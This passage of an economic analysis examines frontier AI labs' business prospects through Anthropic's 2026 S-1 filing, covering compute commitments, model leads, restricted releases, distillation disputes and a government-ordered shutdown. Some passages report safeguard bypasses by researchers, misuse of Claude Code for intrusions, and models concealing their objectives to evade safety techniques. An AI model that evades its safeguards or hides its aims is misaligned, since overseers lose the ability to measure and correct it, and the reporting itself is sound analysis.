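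Even so, the adjusted margin is important evidence because operating costs include research for future models, which means sales of current models were covering most of the cost of developing the next ones. Anthropic also appears to depend less on new money from investors than the film-studio comparison suggests. Armstrong calculates that it had used up less than $10 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised, and Sacra reports that its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026.

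Estimates of g and F are still uncertain. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, while computing and infrastructure for research cost $9.7 billion. This would mean a gross margin of about 85% and a very expensive next model. But Sacra's figures imply that all compute and infrastructure cost only $8.9 billion in the same period. The two must be using different definitions, and Sacra warns that its ratio of revenue to compute does not establish a gross margin.

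There is less evidence for OpenAI. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, well below the $81 billion Anthropic had reached a month earlier, though ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. Revenue alone does not show what a lead is worth to OpenAI, because it does not show how much the company spends on serving those users and how much on new models. Astra matched Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' index and cost much less per task, yet OpenAI still earned less than Anthropic, so an equally good model does not necessarily bring in equal revenue.

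### Costs agreed years ahead

By November, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. Sacra reports that about $447.5 billion is due before 2031 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments not included in the total.

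Customers have promised far less in return. Anthropic's contracted future revenue was $13.8 billion at the end of September, about two months of sales at October's pace. Kahn notes that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and that about 80% of revenue depends on usage. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending, which makes its revenue safer but gives up some margin.

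Long-term chip contracts can reduce a lab's profit after its lead ends. In the earlier example, gross profit falls from $4 billion to $0.5 billion a month when the lead ends. Suppose revenue falls from $6 billion to $1.5 billion while the cost of serving customers falls from $2 billion to $1 billion. If the lab has already agreed to pay for the chips, its costs stay at $2 billion and it loses $0.5 billion a month instead. The profit from a six-month lead then drops from $12 billion to $6 billion, and the break-even lead rises from 2.6 months to 4.7. The lab could offset some of this loss by using spare chips for research or renting them out, but other labs may also have spare chips, which would make renting harder.

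Some of the commitments are firmer than others. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examined contracts worth $630 billion and found that 70% by value were non-cancellable. Anthropic is also not close to running out of money. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and has since raised about $81 billion from its share sale. Together these would cover the next year's commitments more than three times over.

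The commitments are more demanding in later years, averaging about $116 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. To keep earning $1.72 for each dollar of compute, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, roughly two and a half times October's pace. This is a modest target given that Anthropic grew twelvefold in the past year, but it might be out of reach if the company loses its lead.

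Doing without long contracts is also expensive. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which it said costs "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. If that computing had cost 30% less, revenue per dollar of compute would have been $2.03, nearly as high as in the second quarter, so the higher price of short-term computing may explain most of the decline. A lab with long contracts has a complementary asset that a faster-growing rival may be unable to get at a reasonable price.

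It also has powerful suppliers. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that lasting profits will go to chip companies and others that control scarce inputs, because labs cannot replace these suppliers and their own customers can leave. AI chips took up 9% of TSMC's most advanced production capacity in 2025, and in an analysis they cite, that share is forecast to reach 90% by 2027. According to Matsuoka, Anthropic pays SpaceX, the parent company of competing lab xAI, about $1.25 billion a month to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1. At that rate, the rent would come to 22% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

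Customer concentration adds a smaller risk. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of revenue over the first nine months of 2026, and none accounted for more than 10%. Their share was 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half, so Anthropic is becoming less dependent on them. The number of customers spending over $100,000 a year grew from 950 to more than 11,900 in 12 months.

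A broad customer base protects a lab when one buyer leaves, but not when a competitor releases a better model, because all 11,900 customers would hear about it on the same day. The largest customers still matter because so many costs are fixed. In the third quarter, five customers accounted for 21% of revenue, or about $3.6 billion, while adjusted operating profit was about $2.5 billion. Losing all five would have wiped out that profit if costs had stayed the same.

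### How one lead might pay for the next

Investors who bought Anthropic's shares were betting on much more than its current models. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. That is nearly 150 times its adjusted operating profit in the third quarter, scaled up to a year. Armstrong thinks a buyer has to believe that Anthropic can make better models than everyone else "essentially until the end of days".

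Relying on staying ahead is more plausible if one lead helps to produce the next. Most simply, a lab with the best model earns more, so it can buy more chips and run more experiments and larger training runs. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.4 billion a year earlier, and paid for most of it out of revenue. Chinese start-ups that give their models away cannot fund such spending this way, but Google and Meta can fund it from their advertising income.

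Customers' use of a lab's models could also help it stay ahead. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, who are generally sceptical of the labs, draw this possibility from the history of search engines. People could switch from Google to Microsoft's search engine at any time, but more searches gave Google better results, which brought it more searches. They doubt that this will work as well for AI, because the most useful data sits on customers' own servers and contracts usually forbid labs to train on it. The gap in scale between Google and Microsoft was also larger than the gap between frontier labs and developers of open models. They concede that coding may be an exception.

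The most ambitious version of this strategy has models do the research. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before Claude Code, and that code per person had risen eightfold by 2026. Progress doesn't necessarily speed up as much, because research also requires good ideas and chips to test them on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a later stage, "closing the loop", in which agents could become able to build and train models themselves. Mowshowitz interprets this as the core of the business plan in the S-1, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't reach this stage.

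In the amended filing, Anthropic wrote that its future models "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which Nolan describes as roughly a doubling in the pace of progress. No existing model had met the threshold. Anthropic lists this possibility among the risks of investing and presents the acceleration as both a danger and an opportunity.

Faster research could make a lead more valuable without making it last longer. Suppose a lab is four months ahead when its models double the pace of its research, and a competitor gets an equally useful research model four months later. The competitor will still be four months behind, but each month now brings twice as much progress. The difference in quality is therefore twice as large, and the lab can charge more. It will also have to replace its models sooner.

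In the example, a lab with a four-month lead makes a profit of $5 billion when a model sells for 12 months. If faster progress cuts the sales period to six months, the profit falls to $2 billion. If the wider gap in capability also doubles gross profit during the lead to $8 billion a month, the profit rises to $18 billion. A self-improving lab could therefore become very profitable without lengthening its lead. The lead itself could grow only if competitors couldn't copy or buy whatever is speeding up the research.

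Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress, meaning better results from the same computing power, has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders' estimates have typically been too high. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

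Kaplan's statement suggests to those who doubt that leads last that a competitor can catch up without matching a frontier lab's budget. Methods spread as researchers change jobs, publish papers and study one another's models, and repeating a known method costs much less than finding it. Others think a lab can renew its lead, and for them the same statement shows that the advantage lies in knowledge, which a lab can keep secret at least for a while. If finding better methods takes many experiments, the lab with the most chips and the best research models should find them first. Which side is right depends on whether a lab discovers new methods faster than its old ones leak out, and Kaplan's statement does not give either rate.

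### Whether buyers will keep needing the best model

A lab's profits could shrink even if it always stayed four months ahead, because the value of a lead depends on how much work the better model does noticeably better. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think such work is already a small part of the economy, and that the hard part of using AI is reorganizing work around it. In their example, a tax authority uses AI to look for fraud. Existing models can do much of the analysis, but officials must legally justify every adverse decision and defend it on appeal, and a slightly better model helps little with that.

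Anthropic's accounts give the essay some support. Armstrong reports that business users of Claude who do not use its coding agent spend less than $75 a month, while the top 5% of users, who do, spend about $1,500. Strong demand for frontier models may therefore come mostly from coding. But coding was also a small market for AI two years ago, and the essay's argument depends on other kinds of work not growing the same way. The essay was also written before the second quarter ended, when Anthropic expected an operating profit of about $559 million. The actual profit was $974 million, though the company returned to a loss in the third quarter, as the essay had warned it might.

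In a scenario paper of July 2026, Matsuoka expects the cost of a frontier training run to rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030, depending on the price of memory chips. Over the same period, the cost of reproducing the previous generation's abilities by building on an open model would fall from tens of millions of dollars to about $5 million. Frontier models would still be the best and could still be profitable, but buyers would pay for them only for unusually demanding work, such as long agentic projects, new science and regulated decisions, and would use open models for everything else.

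Both cost estimates are open to question. The high one assumes that labs will keep increasing training compute 2.5-fold a year, and Kaplan's remarks suggest that they may not need to. The low one covers only the final training of a model that somebody else has already paid to build, so it holds only if others keep releasing new open models.

Matsuoka assigns probabilities to five futures. Closed labs keep some pricing power in three of them: demand grows fast enough to absorb all the new computing capacity (20%), labs handle the hard cases that cheaper models pass up to them (18%), or governments restrict trade in models (12%). In the other two, owners of older, paid-off chips set prices (25%), or demand falls short of expectations and the market crashes (25%). The 50–50 split between the two groups is a judgement, and he changed the figure for a crash several times while revising the paper,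 from 15% to as high as 30%.

There are early signs of the niche, though none is decisive. Models costing under $1 per million input tokens rose from 18% of OpenRouter's requests in January 2026 to 41% in June. Matsuoka also cites a survey in which roughly 60% of companies said they were limiting their spending on AI. Companies that limit their spending have a reason to ask which jobs need the best model, a question many could ignore while they were experimenting.

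A niche can be very profitable if it is large enough for the number of labs in it. Suppose three labs each train one frontier model a year at Matsuoka's 2030 prices. They would need a combined gross profit of $54 billion to $114 billion a year to pay for the training runs alone, before salaries and failed experiments. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue was about $130 billion in the autumn of 2026, before subtracting the cost of serving customers. The niche would therefore have to be nearly as big as those two companies' entire business is now, unless one of the three labs dropped out.

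## Restricting access and preventing copying

A lab would not have to replace its models so quickly if competitors took longer to match them. It can slow competitors down by limiting who can use its best model, and for what. The lab can keep the model for its own staff, offer it only to vetted customers, or sell it widely and monitor how people use it. Labs usually give safety as their reason for controlling access, but the decision also affects their revenue, their use of scarce chips and how easily others can copy their models.

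### Mythos and Fable

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to sell widely. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic feared what attackers could do with the model, so it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The partners were to use it for defence and shared up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that on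 June 2 the company extended the programme to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care.

A week later, Anthropic put most of the same abilities on general sale in Claude Fable 5 and launched Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. It described the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers any that seem to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners got the model without the hacking safeguards, and Anthropic planned a similar programme for selected biologists. It also required all users of either model to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks.

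Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly Anthropic changed its position. In less than three months, the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version.

| Model | First offered in 2026 | Who could use it | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 | About 50 organizations, later about 200 | $25 / $125 |
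| Claude Mythos 5 | June 9 | Glasswing partners | $10 / $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | General public | $10 / $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26 | About 20 companies, then the general public from July 9 | $5 / $30 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | By November | Vetted security teams and life scientists | $8 / $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By November | General public | $8 / $40 |

Mythos and Fable have had the same list price since June, which suggests that Anthropic did not restrict Mythos mainly to charge more for it. However, Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much as its successor, Mythos 5, which Anthropic called comparable or somewhat stronger. The higher price may have reflected scarcity or the expense of running the model.

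Most customers would also have little reason to pay extra for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2 on a test of scientific research by agents, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Anthropic is therefore restricting work in two fields more than access to a model. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

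OpenAI's restricted release was shorter and came at the government's request. On June 26, OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 models but offered them only to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices had asked for the restriction, the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that it had not expected to need government approval for each of the roughly 20 customers.

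In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making restricted access of this kind "the long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. Sol did not reach the highest level of cyber risk under OpenAI's own rules. In tests on two web browsers, it found flaws but did not build a complete working attack on its own. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House then cleared a general launch for July 9. The limited preview had lasted 13 days.

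### What a lab gains and loses by waiting

The earlier example of a six-month lead shows what a delay can cost. The lab made a gross profit of $27 billion over 12 months, earning $4 billion a month while it was ahead and $0.5 billion a month afterwards. Suppose it instead holds the finished model back for two months, earns $0.5 billion a month from its old model, and still replaces the new model on the original date.

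Waiting to sell the model either lowers the lab's profit or leaves it unchanged, depending on how rivals catch up. If they work independently and take six months from the day the model is finished, the lab has only four months to sell the model before they catch up, and its gross profit falls from $27 billion to $20 billion. If they can catch up only by studying the model's answers for six months, those six months begin only when sales do, and the lab still makes $27 billion.

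A lab that holds a model back therefore has to benefit from it in some other way, such as by using it internally. Anthropic says that its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that nine of the 14 targets they tried yielded strong candidates. A lab could also use a withheld model to help develop its successor, and this would be worth far more if it helped produce the lab's next lead over competitors.

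Restricting access can also lower a lab's legal exposure. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) summarizes what Anthropic told investors in its S-1. The company had determined that a Chinese state-supported group manipulated Claude Code in September 2025 to try to break into about 30 organizations, and succeeded in a few cases. It warned that failing to prevent such misuse could lead to regulatory action, damage to its reputation and lost business. A model that is much better at hacking increases that risk, which a lab can reduce by selling the model only to vetted customers.

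A lab that is short of chips also loses less revenue by turning customers away, because it could not have served them all. Anthropic originally planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until June 22, then charge for it by use until the company had more capacity. In July it announced that Fable 5 would instead stay in its more expensive subscriptions, for up to half of a user's limit. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the change to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. He wonders whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free up enough chips.

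Monitoring can also drive customers away. Anthropic acknowledged in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that its 30-day data rule "carries real costs for us with customers". It has since developed a system that monitors data stored on the customer's own infrastructure, so that companies with strict privacy rules can use Mythos without Anthropic keeping their data. A lab that restricts a model to 200 organizations also learns only from those organizations, whereas a public release would let it learn from many thousands of businesses how they use the model and where it fails them.

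The biggest drawback of restricting access is that rivals keep developing their own models. On June 2, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to 12 months. OpenAI reported 24 days later, and 80 days after Mythos Preview was announced, that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of cyberattack skills, while using about a third as many output tokens. OpenAI ran the comparison itself and it covers a single test, so it does not show that the models were equal overall. But OpenAI was not a launch partner, and keeping Mythos off the market evidently did not stop OpenAI from reaching a similar level in cyberattack skills, the field Anthropic was most anxious to restrict.

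### How distillation works

Restricting access should hold back a competitor more if that competitor learns from the model's answers. Distillation uses a strong model, the teacher, to train a weaker one, the student. The student's developer sends the teacher many prompts, such as programming problems, collects the answers and trains the student to reproduce them. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this sum over all the tokens:

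−Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

P is the probability the student assigns to each token of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Labs routinely train smaller, cheaper models this way, with their own models as teachers. They can then also use the probabilities the teacher assigned to the tokens it did not choose. An outsider usually sees only the text, which contains less information.

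Distillation is efficient because the student model's developer does not have to search for good answers. If a student solves a certain kind of problem 1% of the time, it needs about 100 attempts to produce each correct solution it can learn from, while a teacher that succeeds half the time needs about two. The developer still has to train or obtain a base model first, and copying helps little with problems that the teacher cannot solve. A student can surpass its teacher through further training, but its developer then has to pay for the search.

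### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of "industrial-scale campaigns" that broke its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions (Fortune, 2026). In June, it accused a fourth, Alibaba, in a letter to two US senators. The figures below are Anthropic's, as reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026).

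| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Date of accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba (Qwen lab) | Over 28.8 million | June 2026 |

Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab ran a campaign from April 22 to June 5 using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

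The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied when TechInformed covered the February claims, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the June ones. Chen and Zhang (2026) got no reply from Alibaba either, but their article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, presents a defence. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told them that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian is right that distillation is common, but the dispute is about using it on another company's model without permission, and he does not address the alleged fraudulent accounts.

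In September, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, the phone maker Xiaomi and others of passing their own users' data to Claude while distilling the model. Caixin reports that China's Commerce Ministry has rejected US officials' distillation accusations, saying they have no basis in fact or law.

The S-1 suggests a much larger problem than the published cases do. Armstrong reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who broke its usage policy, mostly labs distilling Claude, and that the company cut them off in August and September. On second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, that share would be $580 million to $810 million.

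The alleged Alibaba campaign would account for very little of the $580 million in revenue if its exchanges were short. At 2,000 output tokens per exchange and Claude Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million output tokens, all 28.8 million exchanges would have cost about $1.4 million, excluding input tokens. To reach $580 million, each exchange would have to cost about $20. Either the exchanges were very long, as agents' work can be, or most of the revenue came from customers Anthropic has not publicly described.

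Enforcing the policy was therefore expensive, but it explains only a small part of Anthropic's slower growth. Even if the company had lost 7% of its revenue for the whole third quarter, growth without the cut-off would have been under 60%, far below the second quarter's 144%.

### How much copying contributes

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 2026 statement that distillation lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips alone would allow. He thinks it can bring them "to within a few months" of American labs, but not level with them. This fits how distillation works, because it trains a new model on the outputs of a finished one. But Amodei gave no measurements to support his estimate, and Anthropic would benefit from stricter rules against its competitors.

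The alleged number of exchanges does not correspond to the quality of each developer's models. Moonshot made the strongest open model of the summer, Kimi K3, although Anthropic had accused it of only about an eighth as many exchanges as it attributed to Alibaba. The best open model before K3 came from Zhipu, which was not among the four developers in the table. This is evidence against distillation having a large effect, but it is weak, because Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detects, and developers may also have distilled models from other labs. A few well-chosen exchanges could also teach a model more than millions of ordinary ones.

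Some Chinese progress cannot have come from Claude's answers. For example, DeepSeek runs its models unusually efficiently, and it could not have learned how to do that from a model's text. DeepSeek is also the developer with by far the fewest alleged exchanges with Claude.

A proper test would compare two copies of the same base model, one trained with the teacher's answers and one without, with the same budget for other training. The accusations count the questions the developers asked, but those counts don't measure how much their models improved. Distillation probably saves followers time and money, and it may help most with skills such as agentic coding, where good worked examples are expensive to produce. There is much less support for the claim that it accounts for most of their progress.

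Investors disagree about what the copying means for Anthropic. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings, who thought doubts about future profits would outweigh any benefit from being seen as a strategic national asset. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, argued that copying confirms the value of the original, and compared Claude to a new car and its imitators to used ones. That comparison is reassuring only as long as buyers can tell Claude from its imitators and are willing to pay more for it.

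### Contracts and chips

A lab's first legal protection is its contract with customers. Anthropic's terms forbid distillation of the kind it alleges, so it can close an account as soon as it finds a violation. Compensation is harder to get from a customer who used a false identity and is in a country where an American judgment may be difficult to enforce. Technical measures are also imperfect. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that one case of illicit distillation involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, even though it had launched Fable with a classifier meant to catch such attempts.

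Export controls do not appear to cover API access to a model. Kevin Wolf, a former US official who used to run the controls, told Osmonbekov that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model". The White House condemned unauthorized distillation in an April memo, but the memo created no penalty. In June, Anthropic asked Congress to respond with tighter controls on advanced computing. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would extend export controls to foreign use of American technology through the cloud when that use poses a serious risk to national security.

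Diplomacy also limits enforcement. Freifeld reports that the Commerce Department held off putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, even though a government committee had found the company to be a security risk. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, thinks the United States will not stop distillation.

Chip controls limit how much computing power a developer has for training on copied answers, running experiments and serving customers, though they do not stop the copying itself. Amodei considers them the most direct way to keep China from overtaking American labs, and regards distillation as a partial way around them. Overseas data centres offered another way around the controls, because Chinese labs could rent Nvidia chips there without importing any.

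According to a November 2026 note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a stricter US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to such data centres.

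When several developers publish open models, a slowdown by one of them matters less than it would if it were the only one. Suppose every new open model matches the best closed model of four months earlier. If only one developer publishes open models, one every six months, their lag behind closed models grows from four months to ten before each new release and averages seven. Doubling the interval to a year raises the average to ten months. If four developers take turns, each on a six-month schedule, a new model appears every six weeks and the lag averages 4.75 months. Even if all four double their intervals, the average rises to only 5.5 months.

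A chip shortage could also make each model weaker, which would increase the lag further. But the rule does not limit how often American developers of open models, such as Meta and Nvidia, can release them.

### When the government controls access

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown that night. Customers could still use Opus 4.8 and other older models. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the order as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

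Freifeld reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could deploy the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, an open model anyone could download, could find the same flaws. If that is correct, the order did little to hinder attackers, even though it took a great deal away from paying customers.

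Some technologists blamed Anthropic's own warnings for the AI export ban. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a Financial Times calculation that about five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, eight times the rate at OpenAI.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company promised the government early access to important new models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing capacity for government research.

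The withdrawal used up much of Fable's head start. GPT-5.6 went on general sale 30 days after Fable 5, and Fable had been available for only about 11 of those days. OpenAI delayed its launch for part of that time while it waited for the White House, so Fable's head start might otherwise have been even shorter.

When Fable returned, customers complained that it now refused basic biology questions and restricted more programming tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, published by the online school DeepLearning.AI. Companies that had built products on Fable worried more that a supplier could cut them off in an evening. Madrona's *Frontier No More?* calls this "kill-switch risk" and argues that companies should build products that let them replace one model with another. It quotes the founder of Fireworks on the advantages of owning a model instead of renting one. Both have an interest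 in that conclusion, since Madrona invests in start-ups that build on other companies' models and Fireworks hosts open models. A buyer who fears a shutdown will pay a smaller premium for trust, which lowers the maximum price the lab can charge.

The shutdown's effect is hard to find in the usage figures. American companies sent a much larger share of their OpenRouter traffic to Chinese models in July than in January, but cheaper and better open models could alone explain that. Anthropic's revenue still grew by nearly half in the third quarter. Customers may have arranged a backup without moving much of their spending, which would strengthen their position in later price negotiations.

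Madrona reports that politicians abroad, especially in Europe, called for more funding for domestic alternatives to Anthropic and OpenAI. Mistral, the French developer, was rumoured to be raising money at a valuation of about $23 billion. *Fable's Return and Fallout* also predicts that governments will build their own models or look for less restrictive partners. Such plans take years to produce a frontier model, if they ever do. But governments can give contracts to local suppliers much sooner, and they are among the customers a pure-play lab would most like to keep.

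Anthropic told investors in the S-1 that similar restrictions could return, last longer or cover more models. It also disclosed that its compliance with export controls had not always been effective, and that outsiders had got around its restrictions. The company wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, under a law passed by Congress and clear rules that apply to every developer. Equal treatment would also suit it commercially, because a delay that applied equally to all labs would not give any of them time to catch up.

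### How much longer a lead lasts

Restricting access does little to extend a lead over other closed labs. OpenAI reported results close to Mythos Preview's on a cyberattack test within 80 days, and within weeks competition from its GPT-5.6 Sol ended Anthropic's attempt to ration Fable. Rules on Chinese companies' use of chips do not slow OpenAI or Google. A lab usually loses its lead to a closed rival before an open model catches up, which limits the value of any restriction.

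A lab can expect to gain more against open models, though probably not quickly. Suppose followers are four months behind and would progress at 90% of the leaders' speed if they could no longer distil the leaders' models. After a year they would be 5.2 months behind, or seven months behind if they progressed at 75% of the leaders' speed. In the earlier example each extra month in the lead was worth $3.5 billion, so even the smaller effect could justify cutting off customers who bring in several hundred million dollars a quarter, provided no closed rival had caught up first. Nobody has established how much followers would slow down, or whether they would slow down at all once they found other ways to train.

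The cut-off in August and September 2026 should provide some evidence of how important distilling Claude was to the Chinese developers. If it was important, the models they train after losing access should fall further behind on private tests, especially at agentic coding. The November chip rule will make the result harder to interpret, because it could slow the same companies at the same time.

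## Safety and trust as reasons to buy

A lab that keeps losing its technical lead could still charge more than its competitors if customers trusted it more. Trust takes years to earn, and a competitor cannot acquire it by training on the outputs of another lab's models. Anthropic relies on trust in this way more than other labs do, because it has made caution part of its brand. Whether caution brings in money depends on what customers mean by trust and whether they can tell a careful lab from one that only sounds careful.

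### What buyers mean by trust

A company that wants an AI supplier it can trust may be worried about any of four things.

| Kind of trust | What the buyer fears | How the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable behaviour | The model makes damaging mistakes or changes without notice | Test it on past work and watch it in use |
| Data protection | The supplier leaks confidential documents or trains on them | Read the contract and ask for an outside audit |
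| Legal and contractual cover | Nobody pays when something goes wrong | Read the contract and the supplier's accounts |
| The developer's conduct | The lab takes risks that outsiders can't see | Mostly look at what it did in the past |

Buyers have reason to pay for reliable behaviour, data protection and legal cover, because they bear the loss when these fail. They have less reason to pay for good conduct, because most of the harm from a careless lab would fall on other people. Suppose a lab's carelessness adds a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but a customer that would bear one ten-thousandth of the damage has a selfish reason to pay only $10,000 a year to prevent it. But moving to a more careful lab won't prevent the accident if the careless one keeps selling to everyone else.

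Legal cover also has limits. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that losses from a catastrophic AI accident could exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Beyond that point, a promise of compensation is worth only what the lab itself can pay, which favours a large lab over a small company that hosts open models.

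A lab can also gain one kind of trust while losing another. Anthropic's 30-day data rule for Fable may be responsible, but it gives a bank one more copy of its documents to worry about.

### Signals, and how rivals copy them

When buyers cannot check quality, good suppliers have trouble charging for it. George Akerlof showed in 1970, with the example of used cars, that bad products can then drive out good ones. Suppose half of AI suppliers are careful and half are careless, and a year's service is worth $10,000 from a careful supplier and $4,000 from a careless one. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000. If careful service costs $8,000 to provide, the careful suppliers will leave the market or stop being careful.

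Careful suppliers therefore look for ways to prove that they are careful, such as audits, published tests and commitments that would be expensive to keep. Another economist, Michael Spence, worked out in 1973 when buyers can learn something from a signal like this. Let P be the extra profit a lab earns if buyers believe it is careful, and suppose the signal costs a careful lab a and a careless lab b. Only the careful lab will send it if:

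a < P < b

If b is also less than P, both labs will send the signal and buyers will learn nothing from it.

Suppose a reputation for care is worth $100 million a year. Any lab could write and publish a safety policy for $2 million, so every lab will. Letting independent experts examine unreleased models might cost a careful lab $5 million in staff time. A careless lab would pay the same $5 million and might also face, say, a 50% chance of losing $400 million in sales because of what the experts find. Its expected cost would then be $205 million, which is more than the reputation is worth, so it would refuse the examination.

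Labs' safety policies now look more like the $2 million signal. Anthropic (2025) noted "considerable overlap" in the core requirements of the voluntary frameworks it had joined. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) points out that rival labs have safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and that pressure from regulators could explain this just as well as Anthropic's example could. Whatever the cause, a buyer who compared the policies would learn little about which lab was more careful.

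Holding back a model is an ambiguous signal, because it suggests that the lab is cautious but also that the model is powerful, which is good advertising. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it considered the model too dangerous, then released it in stages, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos is ambiguous in the same way.

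The seller may not know how safe its product is either. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure alignment (how well a model's aims match what its developers intended) "may decline as a result". If so, audits would be weaker evidence that a model is safe, though they could still show how hard a lab has tried to make it safe.

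### Whether customers pay more for safety

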